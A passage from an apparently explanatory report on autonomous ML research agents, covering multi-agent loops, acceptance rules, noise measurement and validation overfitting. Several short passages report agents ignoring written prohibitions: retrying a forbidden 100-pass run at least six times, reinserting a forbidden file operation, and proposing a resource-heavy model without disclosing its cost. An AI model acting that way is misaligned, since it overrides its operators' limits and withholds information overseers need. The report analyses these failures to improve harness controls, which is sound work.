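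**Repeated tests of known failures.** Training the hierarchy model for 100 passes through the data made it overfit. The program file included this result and an instruction not to try it again, but the agent tried it at least six times, usually reasoning that circumstances had changed. A language model can't hold the whole history of a long campaign in its context, and it may decide that a warning it does read no longer applies. The harness should enforce a rule this simple by rejecting any run longer than a set number of passes.

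In one run, the agent spent five consecutive experiments adjusting the same architecture, and every result was within 0.008 of their shared starting point. It never concluded that further adjustments were unlikely to help.

**The agent disregarded the resources its experiments needed.** It treated a 15-hour run on several GPUs as no more serious than a 30-minute test, and it proposed one model that needed far more memory than the baseline without mentioning this. Chandran and colleagues leave this problem open. Making the agent write down the compute, memory and expected gain before each run would partly fix it, because the harness could then hold unusually demanding proposals for a person to approve.

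### Amazon's three-agent loop

In the expensive project, two more agents joined the one that wrote the training code. One cycle of the loop goes like this:

1. The first agent reads the program file, summaries of recent experiments, the best script so far and any current advice from the third agent. It then writes a complete new training script.
2. The second agent, called the Code Fixer, looks for faults that would waste the run, such as idle GPUs or memory leaks, and rewrites the script to remove them.
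3. The harness trains the model, and the evaluator computes Recall@6.
4. If the score beats the best so far by more than a set margin, the harness keeps the script and deletes the third agent's advice.
5. If the best score has risen by less than 8 per cent over the last five experiments, the third agent, called the Criticizer, reads the history and writes two to five sentences suggesting a different kind of design.
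6. The harness adds the score and a summary to the program file, and the next cycle begins.

The 8 per cent is relative, so if the best score five experiments ago was 5.48 per cent, it must now be at least 5.92 per cent to keep the Criticizer from reacting. Chandran and colleagues chose the five-experiment window by trial and error. With a window of three, the Criticizer reacted to noise, and with eight, it reacted too late to save much computing.

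The Code Fixer edits the script itself because an earlier arrangement failed. A reviewing agent used to describe the bugs and leave the agent that wrote the script to fix them. In one campaign, the reviewer returned unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the writing agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times. When the Code Fixer replaced the reviewer, it corrected 14 bugs in the first script it handled.

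The Criticizer gave its most useful advice when the score had stalled at 5.48 per cent. The first agent had been trying new ways to combine compressed descriptions of each book. The Criticizer wrote that the problem was the input, and that the model needed information about which books people buy together. The score rose to 5.98 per cent within three experiments and later to 6.90 per cent.

### How much each agent added

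Engineers had spent four weeks tuning the baseline by hand. The table shows the best score at each stage of the campaign.

| Stage | Best Recall@6 | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent, settings and architecture options only | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent, free to rewrite the code | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82× |

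The last figure is too high because it comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The final model averaged 6.18 per cent across all 11, or 1.63 times the baseline. That is still a large gain, but Chandran and colleagues report this average only for the final model. If the earlier stages were evaluated on typical dates, the step from 5.48 per cent added about 0.7 points instead of 1.4.

The table also can't show how much each agent contributed, because each stage began with everything learned in the earlier ones. A single agent might have reached 5 per cent with the same number of extra experiments. Chandran and colleagues think this unlikely, because the single agent had stopped improving and the score jumped soon after the Criticizer's advice. The case for the Code Fixer is stronger, because anyone can inspect the bugs it removed and estimate the hours they would have wasted. The direct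 evidence for the Criticizer is one jump of half a point. A proper test would run the loop several times with and without each agent, which is hard to afford at hundreds of dollars an experiment.

In the cheap project, a person gave the new directions between runs. The first, to use descriptions based only on the books' content, lowered the best coherence from 0.692 to 0.633. Adding data on customer behaviour then raised it to 0.735. A new direction is a hypothesis that may fail, so the best earlier version should stay available.

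### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows a single agent at University College Dublin through about 100 experiments, which took ten weeks and roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to design a vision transformer to classify images. Vision transformers normally use attention to compare different parts of an image, but this one could use it only to compare channels, the different features that the network computes across the whole image. The agent therefore had few published recipes to copy.

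On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. The first change, adding a standard feed-forward layer to each attention block, gave 21.41 points, or about 80 per cent of the gain, and progress then slowed sharply.

| Experiments | Main kind of change | Kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Basic architecture | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | Training settings and layout | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
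| 14–42 | Mostly settings | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |
| The next 21 | Mostly new code, with access to the literature | 8 of 21 | 0.19 points |

One change the agent kept during the plateau gained 0.01 points, which is one image in ten thousand and could easily be chance.

The plateau ended when the team let the agent search papers and code repositories. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and the agent kept changes almost twice as often as during the plateau. But the team also changed the written brief at the same time, to permit code-level changes and require a source for each idea. Any of these three changes could have caused the recovery. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge this, but elsewhere they call the range of actions open to the agent the most important influence on its productivity. One run can't establish that. The recovery was also modest, adding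 1.49 points in 21 experiments, compared with 0.99 points in the 29 before.

The team recorded nine interventions:

| Type | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Starting | Wrote the research question, the limits and the workflow |
| Repair | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| New tools | Gave it access to the literature and permission to change code |
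| New scale (twice) | Moved to a larger model and CIFAR-100, then to ImageNet, a much larger image collection |
| Direction | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| Memory | Made it read the whole log at the start of each session, and introduced a short summary |
| Novelty | Demanded bolder ideas and listed five examples |
| Stopping | Ended the campaign after 18 experiments on ImageNet |

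Safdar and Saadeldin describe the agent as making all the tactical decisions, but people had more influence than one might expect from nine interventions. The agent later tried versions of all five example ideas it had been given. The team also wrote scripts to stop it from misreading the job queue and from training on the shared login machine. During active phases, someone spent one to two hours a day watching for failures.

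The final phase shows why someone had to watch the agent. On ImageNet, it kept only two of its 18 changes, and accuracy rose from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent. After making the better of the two, it tried five variations on the same component, and all failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it was time to try a different family of designs, then proposed another variation.

### Why "keep only if better" misses some improvements

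Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this caution on the acceptance rule. An agent that keeps a change only if the score improves is doing greedy hill-climbing. It ends up with a solution that small changes can't improve, though a very different one may score higher.

Suppose that a wider network needs a lower learning rate. The bits-per-byte scores below are invented, and lower is better.

| Version | Score |
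|---|---|
| Current program | 1.000 |
| Wider network | 1.004 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.003 |
| Both | 0.990 |

The agent tries the wider network, gets 1.004 and reverts it. It then tries the lower learning rate on the original network, gets 1.003 and reverts that too. The program is now back where it started, with two failures in the log. To reach 0.990 one change at a time, the agent would have to keep a version that scores worse than the current one, and the rule forbids that. In general, the rule misses a pair of changes *a* and *b* to a program *s* whenever

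f(s + a) ≥ f(s), f(s + b) ≥ f(s), but f(s + a + b) < f(s)

where *f* is the score. More experiments don't help if the agent keeps making them one at a time from the same starting point. It has to make both changes at once, or keep the worse version for a while and build on it.

The rule explains only part of the Dublin agent's behaviour. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even though nothing stopped it from trying another bold one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this to the language model, but they didn't test a different rule, so their division between the effects of the rule and the model is a judgement.

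*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) gives an example of what a looser rule can find. An agent was tuning the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the best error in following speed commands was about 0.27. Reducing the reward for a regular gait gave 0.271, and a heavier penalty for wrong body height gave 0.275. A strict rule would probably have rejected at least the second change. The agent combined both changes with a heavier penalty for tilting and got 0.266. The differences are so small that the improvement may be partly luck, but testing the combination took only one run.

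### Human and agent development compared

Knowing how people avoid getting stuck would help. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on the same seven competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The data were 430 human work histories from public notebooks, along with runs by two agents. Codex edited a single working copy, while *MLEvolve* (2026) grew a tree of candidate programs. Both agents used the small model GPT-5.4-mini and had twelve hours per competition.

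Yan and colleagues counted an edit as a "pivot" if it changed the underlying model, the data representation, the objective or the validation method. People pivoted in 25 per cent of their edits, Codex in 9 per cent and MLEvolve in 58 per cent. In the three versions after a pivot, people's scores improved more often than they fell, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. So telling an agent to change direction more often won't necessarily help.

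Top human competitors also went back to approaches they had set aside. They did so in 9 per cent of the versions that could have been a return, and 78 per cent of those returns ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to. Codex went back once in 658 chances and MLEvolve never in 344. The measure is unfair to MLEvolve, however, because Yan and colleagues treat each path through its search tree as a separate history. If MLEvolve goes back to an old program and starts a new branch, the abandoned work lies on another path, so the measure doesn't count the return.

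Codex and the top competitors also differed in how they combined several models' predictions. When Codex edited a combination, 78 per cent of its edits only changed the weights of models already in it, while top competitors more often added a new model. In the human histories, the next version was more likely to improve after a model was added or changed, and less likely to improve after reweighting.

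These differences led to a prompt of about a thousand tokens, which the harness sent to Codex every 30 minutes. Its instructions included to stop making repeated small adjustments and to check whether the agent had settled into one kind of task. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and the changes in the other two were within the noise. Repeating a reminder without the planning advice didn't help, so the advice must have caused the improvement.

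The comparison is limited because people worked for weeks, not all of their work was public, and the analysis of behaviour covered only ten Codex runs (four of them very short) and three MLEvolve searches. Stronger models may behave differently, though the Dublin agent, which ran on a frontier model, also never went back to an abandoned branch.

### Checking before a run or reverting after it

Whether to check code before a run depends on what a failure costs. If *C* is the cost of a run, *p* the share of runs that fail because of a bug, *d* the share of those bugs that the check catches and *k* the cost of the check, then checking saves money when

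p × d × C > k

Assume that *p* is 18 per cent, the failure rate in Amazon's expensive project, and that the check costs $3 and catches half the failures. If a failure wastes the full cost of a run, the check saves on average 0.18 × 0.5 × 760 = $68 on a $760 run and 9 cents on a $1 run. It breaks even when a run costs 3 / 0.09, or about $33.

A checker that rewrites code can also break it. If it ruins one run in 50, that adds an average of $15 to the cost of each $760 run, which cuts the net saving from $65 to $50 and raises the break-even point to $43. Over 60 experiments at 14 hours each, the check would still prevent about five failures and save about 75 hours, before subtracting the time lost to about one ruined run.

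Below the break-even point, it is better to let the code fail and then revert it. In one run of Amazon's low-cost project, the harness did this after 4 of 21 experiments. A short trial on a little data is almost always worth adding because it catches most crashes within a minute. But it may not reveal a memory leak or an idle GPU, so a person or program still needs to read the code for a long run.

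### One experiment at a time or several

The Dublin team ran one experiment at a time so that each result had one clear cause. A team can run several at once and still identify the causes if the experiments form a grid. In the example above, three runs are enough to test the wider network, the lower learning rate and both together, which shows the effect of each change alone and of the two combined.

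SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, gave an agent 16 GPUs for Karpathy's training task. The agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, in batches of 10 to 13. It tried six model widths in one batch and used the trend to go straight to the best. By SkyPilot's figures, it matched the best score of a one-GPU search in a ninth of the time, for $300 of GPU time and $9 in calls to the language model. Sixteen GPUs for a ninth of the time is about 1.8 times as much computing, because the agent ran experiments that a sequential search would have skipped.

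Running experiments one at a time makes sense when runs are expensive and each result is likely to change the next choice. Batches are better when GPUs would otherwise sit idle or when two ideas probably affect each other. Ten rejected ideas make 45 pairs, which is too many to test, so the agent should give a reason for each pair it tries. Safdar and Saadeldin also suggest setting aside an experiment at regular intervals for a mechanism the agent hasn't tried, and continuing to develop two or three rival designs, but they haven't tested either suggestion.

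### What the log must hold

The Dublin log had seven fields: a title, the motivation, the source of the idea, the exact change, the expected cost, the result and whether the agent kept the change. When the team briefly dropped this template to save tokens, they thought the agent's decisions got worse.

The log should also include the conditions of each test, because a finding can reverse when they change. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered the Dublin model's accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but with a larger model on CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 0.77 points. An entry with only the words "mixup hurts" would have ruled out a useful change. Here is an entry for the invented speech model from the sample program file, with two extra fields at the end.

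| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | E23: 12 layers instead of 8 |
| Motivation | Errors are mostly between similar words, so a deeper model may help |
| Source | The agent's own guess |
| Change | `n_layers = 12`, commit 4f1c |
| Expected cost | 10 minutes |
| Result | `val_error` 5.9, but 31 ms per clip. INVALID |
| Status | Reverted |
| Conditions | 10-minute run, standard convolutions |
| Try again if | Another change brings the time under 20 ms |

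The last field shows whether a failure is permanent or depends on something else. It also gives the agent a way to return to abandoned work, which Codex lacked in *TraceML*.

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) give good evidence that shared records of failure help. They added a list of known bugs and working fixes to AIDE, an agent that explores several versions of a program, and showed the list to every branch. Across 90 two-hour runs on tabular data, the share of bugs that the agent had encountered before fell from 46 to 7.8 per cent, and the number of runs without a valid result fell from 17 to none. The number of runs good enough for a gold medal rose from 22 to 38. A second agent, ML-Master, improved by a similar amount. All the runs used GPT-5-mini, and a stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes even without the list.

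Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, adds two rules. A separate agent writes the record, so that the agent that failed can't describe its attempt as a near miss. Before the next experiment, the research agent must adopt or reject each record and explain why. On a set of scientific coding tasks, an agent given one record condensed from three failed attempts had a pass rate of 47.4 per cent, against 44.7 per cent for an agent given the raw output of all three. The rules are sensible, but this is weak evidence for them. If there were 38 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the difference is one task.

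Old lessons can also mislead. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) halves the weight of each lesson every 30 days, so after ten weeks a lesson has about a fifth of its original weight. That suits a warning about a software bug that someone may since have fixed, but a fact such as the size of the GPU's memory should keep its full weight until somebody changes the hardware. When the log gets too long for the agent to read, a short summary can hold the main findings while the full entries remain searchable.

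### When to intervene and when to stop

Several systems intervene only when they detect a sign of trouble, because intervening after every disappointing result would leave the agent no time to follow an idea through. In *AutoSOTA* (2026), a monitoring agent steps in only when the main agent appears stuck. *AutoRL* (2026) takes the same approach within a single training run. Its agents left the settings alone for 100 steps, then began changing them after progress stopped, and accuracy rose from a plateau of at most 29.74 per cent to 41.58 per cent. That example has no matching run without the changes, so some of the rise might have happened anyway.

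The trigger should be a number that the harness computes, because asking an agent to judge its own progress isn't enough. The Dublin agent wrote in its notes that it was stuck, then carried on. Amazon's five-experiment window is a reasonable start, but the 8 per cent threshold suits a project with large gains still to find. In a mature project, where a good change is worth 0.5 per cent, it would fire all the time. Errors call for a faster response than slow progress does, and three identical crashes justify stopping at once.

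An intervention should change what the agent can see or do. A new kind of input data or access to the literature gives the agent options it didn't have, but an instruction to "be more creative" doesn't.

*ROAR* (Lin, Ramani and colleagues, 2026) examines how long to wait before giving up on a stalled run. It pooled 928 runs by systems in which a language model repeatedly tries to improve a program, and measured how often a stalled run improved when it continued for a third as many steps again, such as ten more steps after 30 without improvement. This usually happened less than 15 per cent of the time, and only around 4 per cent of the time after longer stalls.

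They then replayed stored runs to compare one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget, dropping each shorter run when it stalled. The shorter runs raised the final score by an average of 18.9 points on a shape-packing puzzle. On a second packing problem the gain was 16.9 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no gain. The best time to wait before dropping a stalled run ranged from 2 to 22 steps, even for the same problem, so no single setting will suit every campaign. Starting again also loses little in optimisation puzzles like these. A model-training campaign with weeks of accumulated improvements would lose more, though it could keep the best program and restart the agent with a fresh context.

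Khandelwal and Gupta's agent worked in batches and stopped when two consecutive batches, which covered most of the remaining settings, failed to beat the best result. That is a good rule for searching known settings. In a wider search space, a plateau may mean only that the agent has run out of one kind of idea, as in Dublin. It is worth intervening once in such a search, by giving the agent a new direction or source of information and a fixed number of further experiments. If those find nothing better, the remaining budget is better spent testing the improvements already found.

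## Telling a real improvement from random variation

A campaign's recorded improvements need testing because every training score is partly luck. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) renamed one variable in a small language model's code, a change that can't affect the model. They then compared single runs of the new version with fresh runs of the old one, and the new version scored better in 8 of 20 comparisons. An agent that keeps any change with a better score would have kept the renaming in those 8 cases.

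### Why identical code gives different scores

Random numbers set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines both, so a different seed leads to a slightly different model. Two runs with the same seed can also differ, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and the rounding errors grow. When runs are limited to five minutes, a machine that happens to be slower also completes fewer training steps.

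The error bar that people usually quote for a benchmark covers only the chance that a different set of questions would have given a different score. It leaves out variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a test in which the training runs differed only in their seed and were scored on the same 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar for a benchmark of that size, which is 3.4 percentage points either way.

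An agent's total score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an unchanged agent passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks in three runs. Across those runs, 20 of the 51 tasks changed between pass and fail, and the totals stayed close only because the changes nearly cancelled out. Each task had about a 26 per cent chance of changing between two runs, which would typically move the total by three or four tasks.

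### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor, σ, is the standard deviation of the score when identical code runs again with another seed. The simplest way to measure it is to run the baseline about ten times, which takes less than an hour with five-minute runs. With longer runs, it is cheaper to use pairs of reruns that the campaign needs anyway. If program *i* scored aᵢ in one run and bᵢ in another, then over *n* such programs

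σ = √( [(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] / 2n )

Subtracting the two scores in a pair cancels out the program's quality, so the pairs can come from different programs. The 2 is there because the difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of one run. Suppose three programs, each run twice, scored 0.9790 and 0.9781; 0.9802 and 0.9808; and 0.9775 and 0.9787 bits per byte. The differences are 0.0009, 0.0006 and 0.0012, and σ is about 0.0007.

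Three pairs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, the true σ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten pairs, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

Researchers can't reuse a σ measured on another project. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes teams of agents that worked on Karpathy's training task, where σ was about 0.0007. Zanolini and Le used the same kind of score on their own small model and found a pooled σ of 0.038, about fifty times as large. Across individual versions of their training code, σ ranged from 0.011 to 0.112, so changing the code can also change σ.

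### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose an agent measures a baseline once and then tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect. It measures each change once and keeps any that beats the best score so far.

All the versions are equally good, so after *k* measurements each is equally likely to have the best score. The newest is therefore the best with probability 1/k. The baseline is measurement 1, so the first change has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the next has 1/3, and the last has 1/101. The expected number of "improvements" is

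1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The final best score is the highest of 101 draws from the same bell curve. If a single draw falls below some point with probability *p*, all 101 fall below it with probability p¹⁰¹. That equals one half when *p* is 0.9932, so the median best score is about 2.47σ above the curve's average. Occasional much higher scores raise the mean best score to 2.5σ above average. The baseline's expected score is the curve's average, so the log shows an apparent gain of about 2.5σ. Rerunning the winner produces a new draw from the same curve, and on average the gain disappears.

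About two of the four improvements expected from luck alone come in the first ten changes, so the chart falls quickly and then flattens, as it does in a successful campaign. The size of the total gain is a better guide than the shape of the curve. With a σ of 0.0007, luck would account for a gain of about 0.0018 bits per byte. The overnight autoresearch session went from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a gain sixteen times as large, so most of it must have another cause, but some of the small steps could still be luck. Late steps are the most doubtful because they tend to be smaller. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that in the logs of AutoSOTA, the average successful change improved the metric by 3.6 per cent early in a run and by only 0.3 per cent later.

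A record score inflated by luck also blocks real improvements. If the record is 2.5σ above that version's true average, a change that raises the average by 1σ has only a 7 per cent chance of beating it in one run. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls this possible effect "lock-in". Rerunning the current best version a few times and using its average score removes most of the problem.

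### Comparing acceptance rules

Gao and colleagues use a rule that reruns only the close cases. Let Δ be the candidate's score minus the score of the current best program, with the sign set so that higher is better:

- If Δ > 2σ, accept the candidate.
- If 0 < Δ ≤ 2σ, run it again with a second seed and accept it only if both runs beat the current best.
- If Δ ≤ 0, reject it.

The agents estimate σ from the pairs produced by these second runs, starting after three pairs and fixing the value after five. This requires no extra runs, but the pairs aren't a random sample because they come only from candidates whose first run was slightly ahead. Until the agents have an estimate, they use a cautious default. The rule is meant to prevent what Gao and colleagues call "champion pollution", in which every agent builds on a program that won by luck.

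The table compares this rule with simpler and stricter ones. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that many runs have established the current best version's true score.

| Rule | Useless changes accepted | Gains of 1σ missed | Gains of 2σ missed | Average runs per useless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement in one run | 50% | 16% | 2% | 1 |
| One run, more than 2σ better | 2% | 84% | 50% | 1 |
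| AutoScientists | 26% | 27% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Four runs, average more than 1σ better | 2% | 50% | 2% | 4 |
| One run, then three more if it is ahead; average of four more than 1σ better | 2% | 53% | 4% | 2.5 |

The AutoScientists rule is less strict than it looks, because nearly half of useless changes appear to improve the score by between 0 and 2σ, and half of those pass the second run. If the current best program's score comes from one ordinary run instead of many, the share of useless changes that pass rises to about 34 per cent. The rule does keep nearly all real gains of 2σ, and it needs only a modest number of extra runs.

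Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate changes improve the result by 2σ and the other 90 have no effect. Accepting any improvement keeps all ten good changes on average, along with 45 useless ones. A 2σ threshold keeps five good and two useless changes. The AutoScientists rule keeps ten good and about 24 useless, and takes roughly 150 runs. Running three more seeds for every candidate that beats the baseline on its first run keeps nearly ten good and two useless, but takes about 265 runs. The extra seeds are worthwhile when runs are short, but when each run takes a day, the 165 additional runs could instead test that many other ideas.

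A strict threshold doesn't prevent false positives across a whole campaign either. If an agent tests 100 useless changes against a 2σ threshold, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one passes. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 3.3σ, at which a single run misses nine out of ten real gains of 2σ.

*RRSI* (2026) describes a system that decides mainly on other grounds, such as running cost, when a candidate's gain is within the noise. The line in the sample program file about keeping shorter code works similarly.

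### Meta's threshold

In Meta's search-ranking campaign, each round of candidates included a control run, which the engineers called a variance probe. A candidate had to beat the control from its round by at least 0.0005 in the weighted score. Li and colleagues set this threshold from the average difference between earlier control runs.

They don't define "average difference", but the natural reading is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Suppose also that the control is a rerun of the current model, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that candidates and controls are equally noisy and independent. The difference between a useless candidate and its control then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average size of such a difference is √(2/π), or about 0.80, of its standard deviation. The chance that a useless candidate beats the control by more than this is

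P(Z > 0.80) ≈ 21%

where Z is a standard normal variable. The value of σ cancels out, so the 21 per cent doesn't depend on how noisy the ranker was.

The agents accepted 325 of the 1,097 candidates, or 29.6 per cent. If all the candidates had been useless, about 233 would have passed. The number of real improvements among the 325 depends on how many candidates were harmful, because a harmful change passes less often than a useless one, so it isn't simply the difference of 92. If no change was harmful and every real improvement passed, about 64 per cent of the accepted changes did nothing. If most of the rejected changes were harmful, far more of the accepted ones were real improvements. Some of the rejected changes were certainly harmful, including one to an optimiser setting that made the score 6.2 per cent worse.

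Candidates in the same round are also compared with the same control run, so false acceptances come in clusters. If the control comes out 1.5σ worse than usual, each useless candidate in that round has a 64 per cent chance of passing. Two or three control runs per round would reduce this problem. Using a fresh control each round does mean that a real improvement never has to beat an old record set by luck.

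The campaign's total gain is much better supported than the individual acceptances. Under the same assumptions, σ is about 0.00044, and the luckiest of 1,097 useless candidates would appear to gain about 0.0014. The score improved by 0.022, and the live test also favoured the final model. Li and colleagues write that the 325 acceptances should "be interpreted as search decisions" and acknowledge that they haven't fully quantified the offline uncertainty. Some of the changes in the final model made the score worse when the agents added them. The agents removed one change after 18 later experiments showed that it did harm.

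### When a loose rule is good enough

Loose rules for accepting changes often do surprisingly well over a whole campaign. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested eight rules for promoting changes to an agent, each with 30 seeds. Promoting whichever candidate scored best raised true performance by 7.04 percentage points on average. A Bonferroni-style rule, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, gained only 2.35 points and sometimes promoted nothing. The paper's own, more careful rule gained about as much as the loose one, 7.02 points, with a cleaner set of promotions. In one run, it promoted three changes, none of them false, while the loose rule promoted nine, one of them false, and both gained just over seven points.

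In a pre-registered study of language models that rewrite their own instructions, Hu and Tang compared a rule that kept any improvement with three stricter rules, using eight seeds in each of four settings. None of the stricter rules beat the loose one overall. On a question-classification task, requiring a standard significance test lowered accuracy by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, because the test rejected too many real gains.

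The best evidence for strictness comes from *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which treats each comparison as a bet. The harness gives the current and new versions the same questions and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by 50 per cent whenever only the new version is right, and falls by 50 per cent whenever only the old one is. The harness accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, as it would after eight wins in a row, and rejects it if the questions run out first. A change that does nothing has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, however often the harness checks the stake.

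ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction, so removing it would be a large, real improvement among many doubtful ones. A loose rule that kept any apparent improvement accepted about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 per cent were false improvements. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement, as did an ordinary paired test. But when the available gain was smaller, the betting rule gained 14 points and the loose rule gained 18.

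These results are compatible, because a strict rule works well when there is one big improvement to find and less well when progress comes from many small ones. All three studies tested edits to prompts or agents rather than training code, so they are only a rough guide to model training, where small gains are also common.

A loose rule is therefore reasonable during a search if runs take little compute, the agent can undo any change, and someone will test the result properly before relying on it. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) also argues for separating the low-compute signal that guides the search from the protected check that certifies the result. However, a change that lowers the true score by half a σ still has a 31 per cent chance of scoring above the current version's true score, so the log can fill with apparent gains while the model slowly gets worse. Rerunning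 both the current best version and the original baseline every 20 experiments or so will reveal this decline.

Leaving all the retesting until the end also has a drawback. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated protein experiments in which each of 60 measurements could test a new candidate or retest an old one. On an artificial set of candidates, the simple strategy that found the best candidate used 23 per cent of its measurements for retests. On two real protein datasets, where noise mattered less, the best strategies hardly retested at all. Three language models retested too much on the artificial set, using between 75 and 94 per cent of their measurements for it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro retested too little, using 14 per cent and often picking a winner it had measured only once. Replacing Gemini's final round with retests recovered only about a quarter of what it lost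 by picking the wrong candidate. It is better to write the retesting rule into the harness than to let the agent decide.

### What to rerun before making a claim

The score that got a change accepted shouldn't also be used to estimate its gain, because selection favours lucky runs (the "winner's curse"). When Zanolini and Le simulated a stream of candidate changes, the total gain measured in the runs that decided acceptance was more than twice the true gain. The same bias inflated Amazon's best Recall@6 score.

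Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds can change its conclusion. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tests ways for a detector of fake medical images to improve itself. The best single result was 87.0, but two reruns of the same method scored 76.5 and 74.5. The three runs averaged 79.3, which was indistinguishable from the score of a version that had learned nothing. Another method averaged 84.0 and was probably the better choice, although it was run only twice.

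**The final program against the original baseline.** Both need new runs, on seeds that played no part in the search. With *m* runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

σ × √(2/m)

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain *g* at the usual 5 per cent level, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

m ≈ 16 × (σ/g)²

Detecting a gain of 2σ takes four runs of each program, a gain of 1σ takes 16, and a gain of 0.5σ takes about 63. When the evaluation consists of separate tasks, comparing the two programs task by task helps. Even so, the robot study could reliably detect only gains of at least 25 percentage points with one run on each of 33 tasks, or 14 points with three runs.

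Researchers also need to check how much the final program's scores vary between runs. If a change has no average benefit but doubles the standard deviation of the scores, its chance of passing a 2σ threshold in one run rises from 2 to 16 per cent. An agent can therefore keep changes that make training less stable without anyone noticing, but a few reruns of the final program will reveal the instability.

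A real total gain doesn't show which of the retained changes produced it. To find out, the researcher removes each change in turn from the final program, keeping the rest, and reruns it. If the score gets worse by more than the uncertainty, the change is helping. If the score stays the same, the change was probably kept because of a lucky run.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* reports both checks on a program that steers one spacecraft to meet another. On fresh seeds, the final version beat the baseline by about 15σ. Removing the agent's edits one at a time showed that five mattered and four seemed to do nothing. But removing those four together made the result worse, so the harness kept them. This can happen when two edits have the same effect, because removing only one leaves the other in place.

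Removing changes one at a time takes many runs when there are many small ones. With 20 changes worth half a σ each, testing every removal at the standard above would take more than a thousand runs. The researcher can use fewer runs by testing the few largest changes individually and removing all the doubtful ones as a group. If the score doesn't drop, the whole group can be left out. If it does, the researcher can split the group in half and test each half. If removing a change breaks later code that depends on it, the researcher can claim only their combined gain.

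## Checking for overfitting to the validation data

Over a campaign, an agent makes hundreds of choices using the same validation examples, and some of the changes it keeps may improve results on those examples but not on the data the model is later used on. This can happen even if training is perfectly repeatable and every score is exact. Rerunning a program with new seeds can't expose every such false gain, because each rerun uses the same examples.

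Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of 5,000 validation images correctly. An agent tries 100 changes, each of which alters the model's answers on a random 4 per cent of images and is as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one. None of the changes improves the model's accuracy on images in general. On these 5,000 images, the effect of a change has a standard deviation of √(0.04 / 5,000), or 0.28 percentage points, so the best of the 100 will look about 0.7 points better than the original. Rerunning the evaluation on the same images will give the same 0.7-point gain, but on 5,000 new images the gain will be zero on average.

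The false gain can also grow, because the agent builds on each winner and uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the data. In the worst case, it can quickly make a validation set unreliable, so it matters how often that happens in practice.

### How often tuning overfits

AutoML researchers have long worried about overfitting to the validation data. Cawley and Talbot showed in 2010 that validation performance can keep improving while test performance gets worse, as recounted in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025). Their clearest evidence came from synthetic data, and they found much less of it in real data.

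Schneider and colleagues set out to measure how common the problem is. At any point in a search, the current choice is the configuration with the best validation score so far. "Overtuning" is the amount by which the current choice does worse on test data than some earlier choice did. To compare different problems, they divide it by the most that tuning had gained:

relative overtuning = (E_now − E_best) / (E_start − E_best)

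Here E_start is the test error of the first configuration, E_best is the lowest test error among all the choices so far, and E_now is the test error of the current choice. If test error starts at 20 per cent, falls to 15 and ends at 16, the search has lost one of the five points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.2. A value of 1 means the current choice is no better than the first configuration, and a value above 1 means it is worse.

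If the final choice in this example has a validation error of 13 per cent, its validation–test gap is 3 points. This gap does not harm the search if every candidate has the same one, because the candidates then rank in the same order on both validation and test error.

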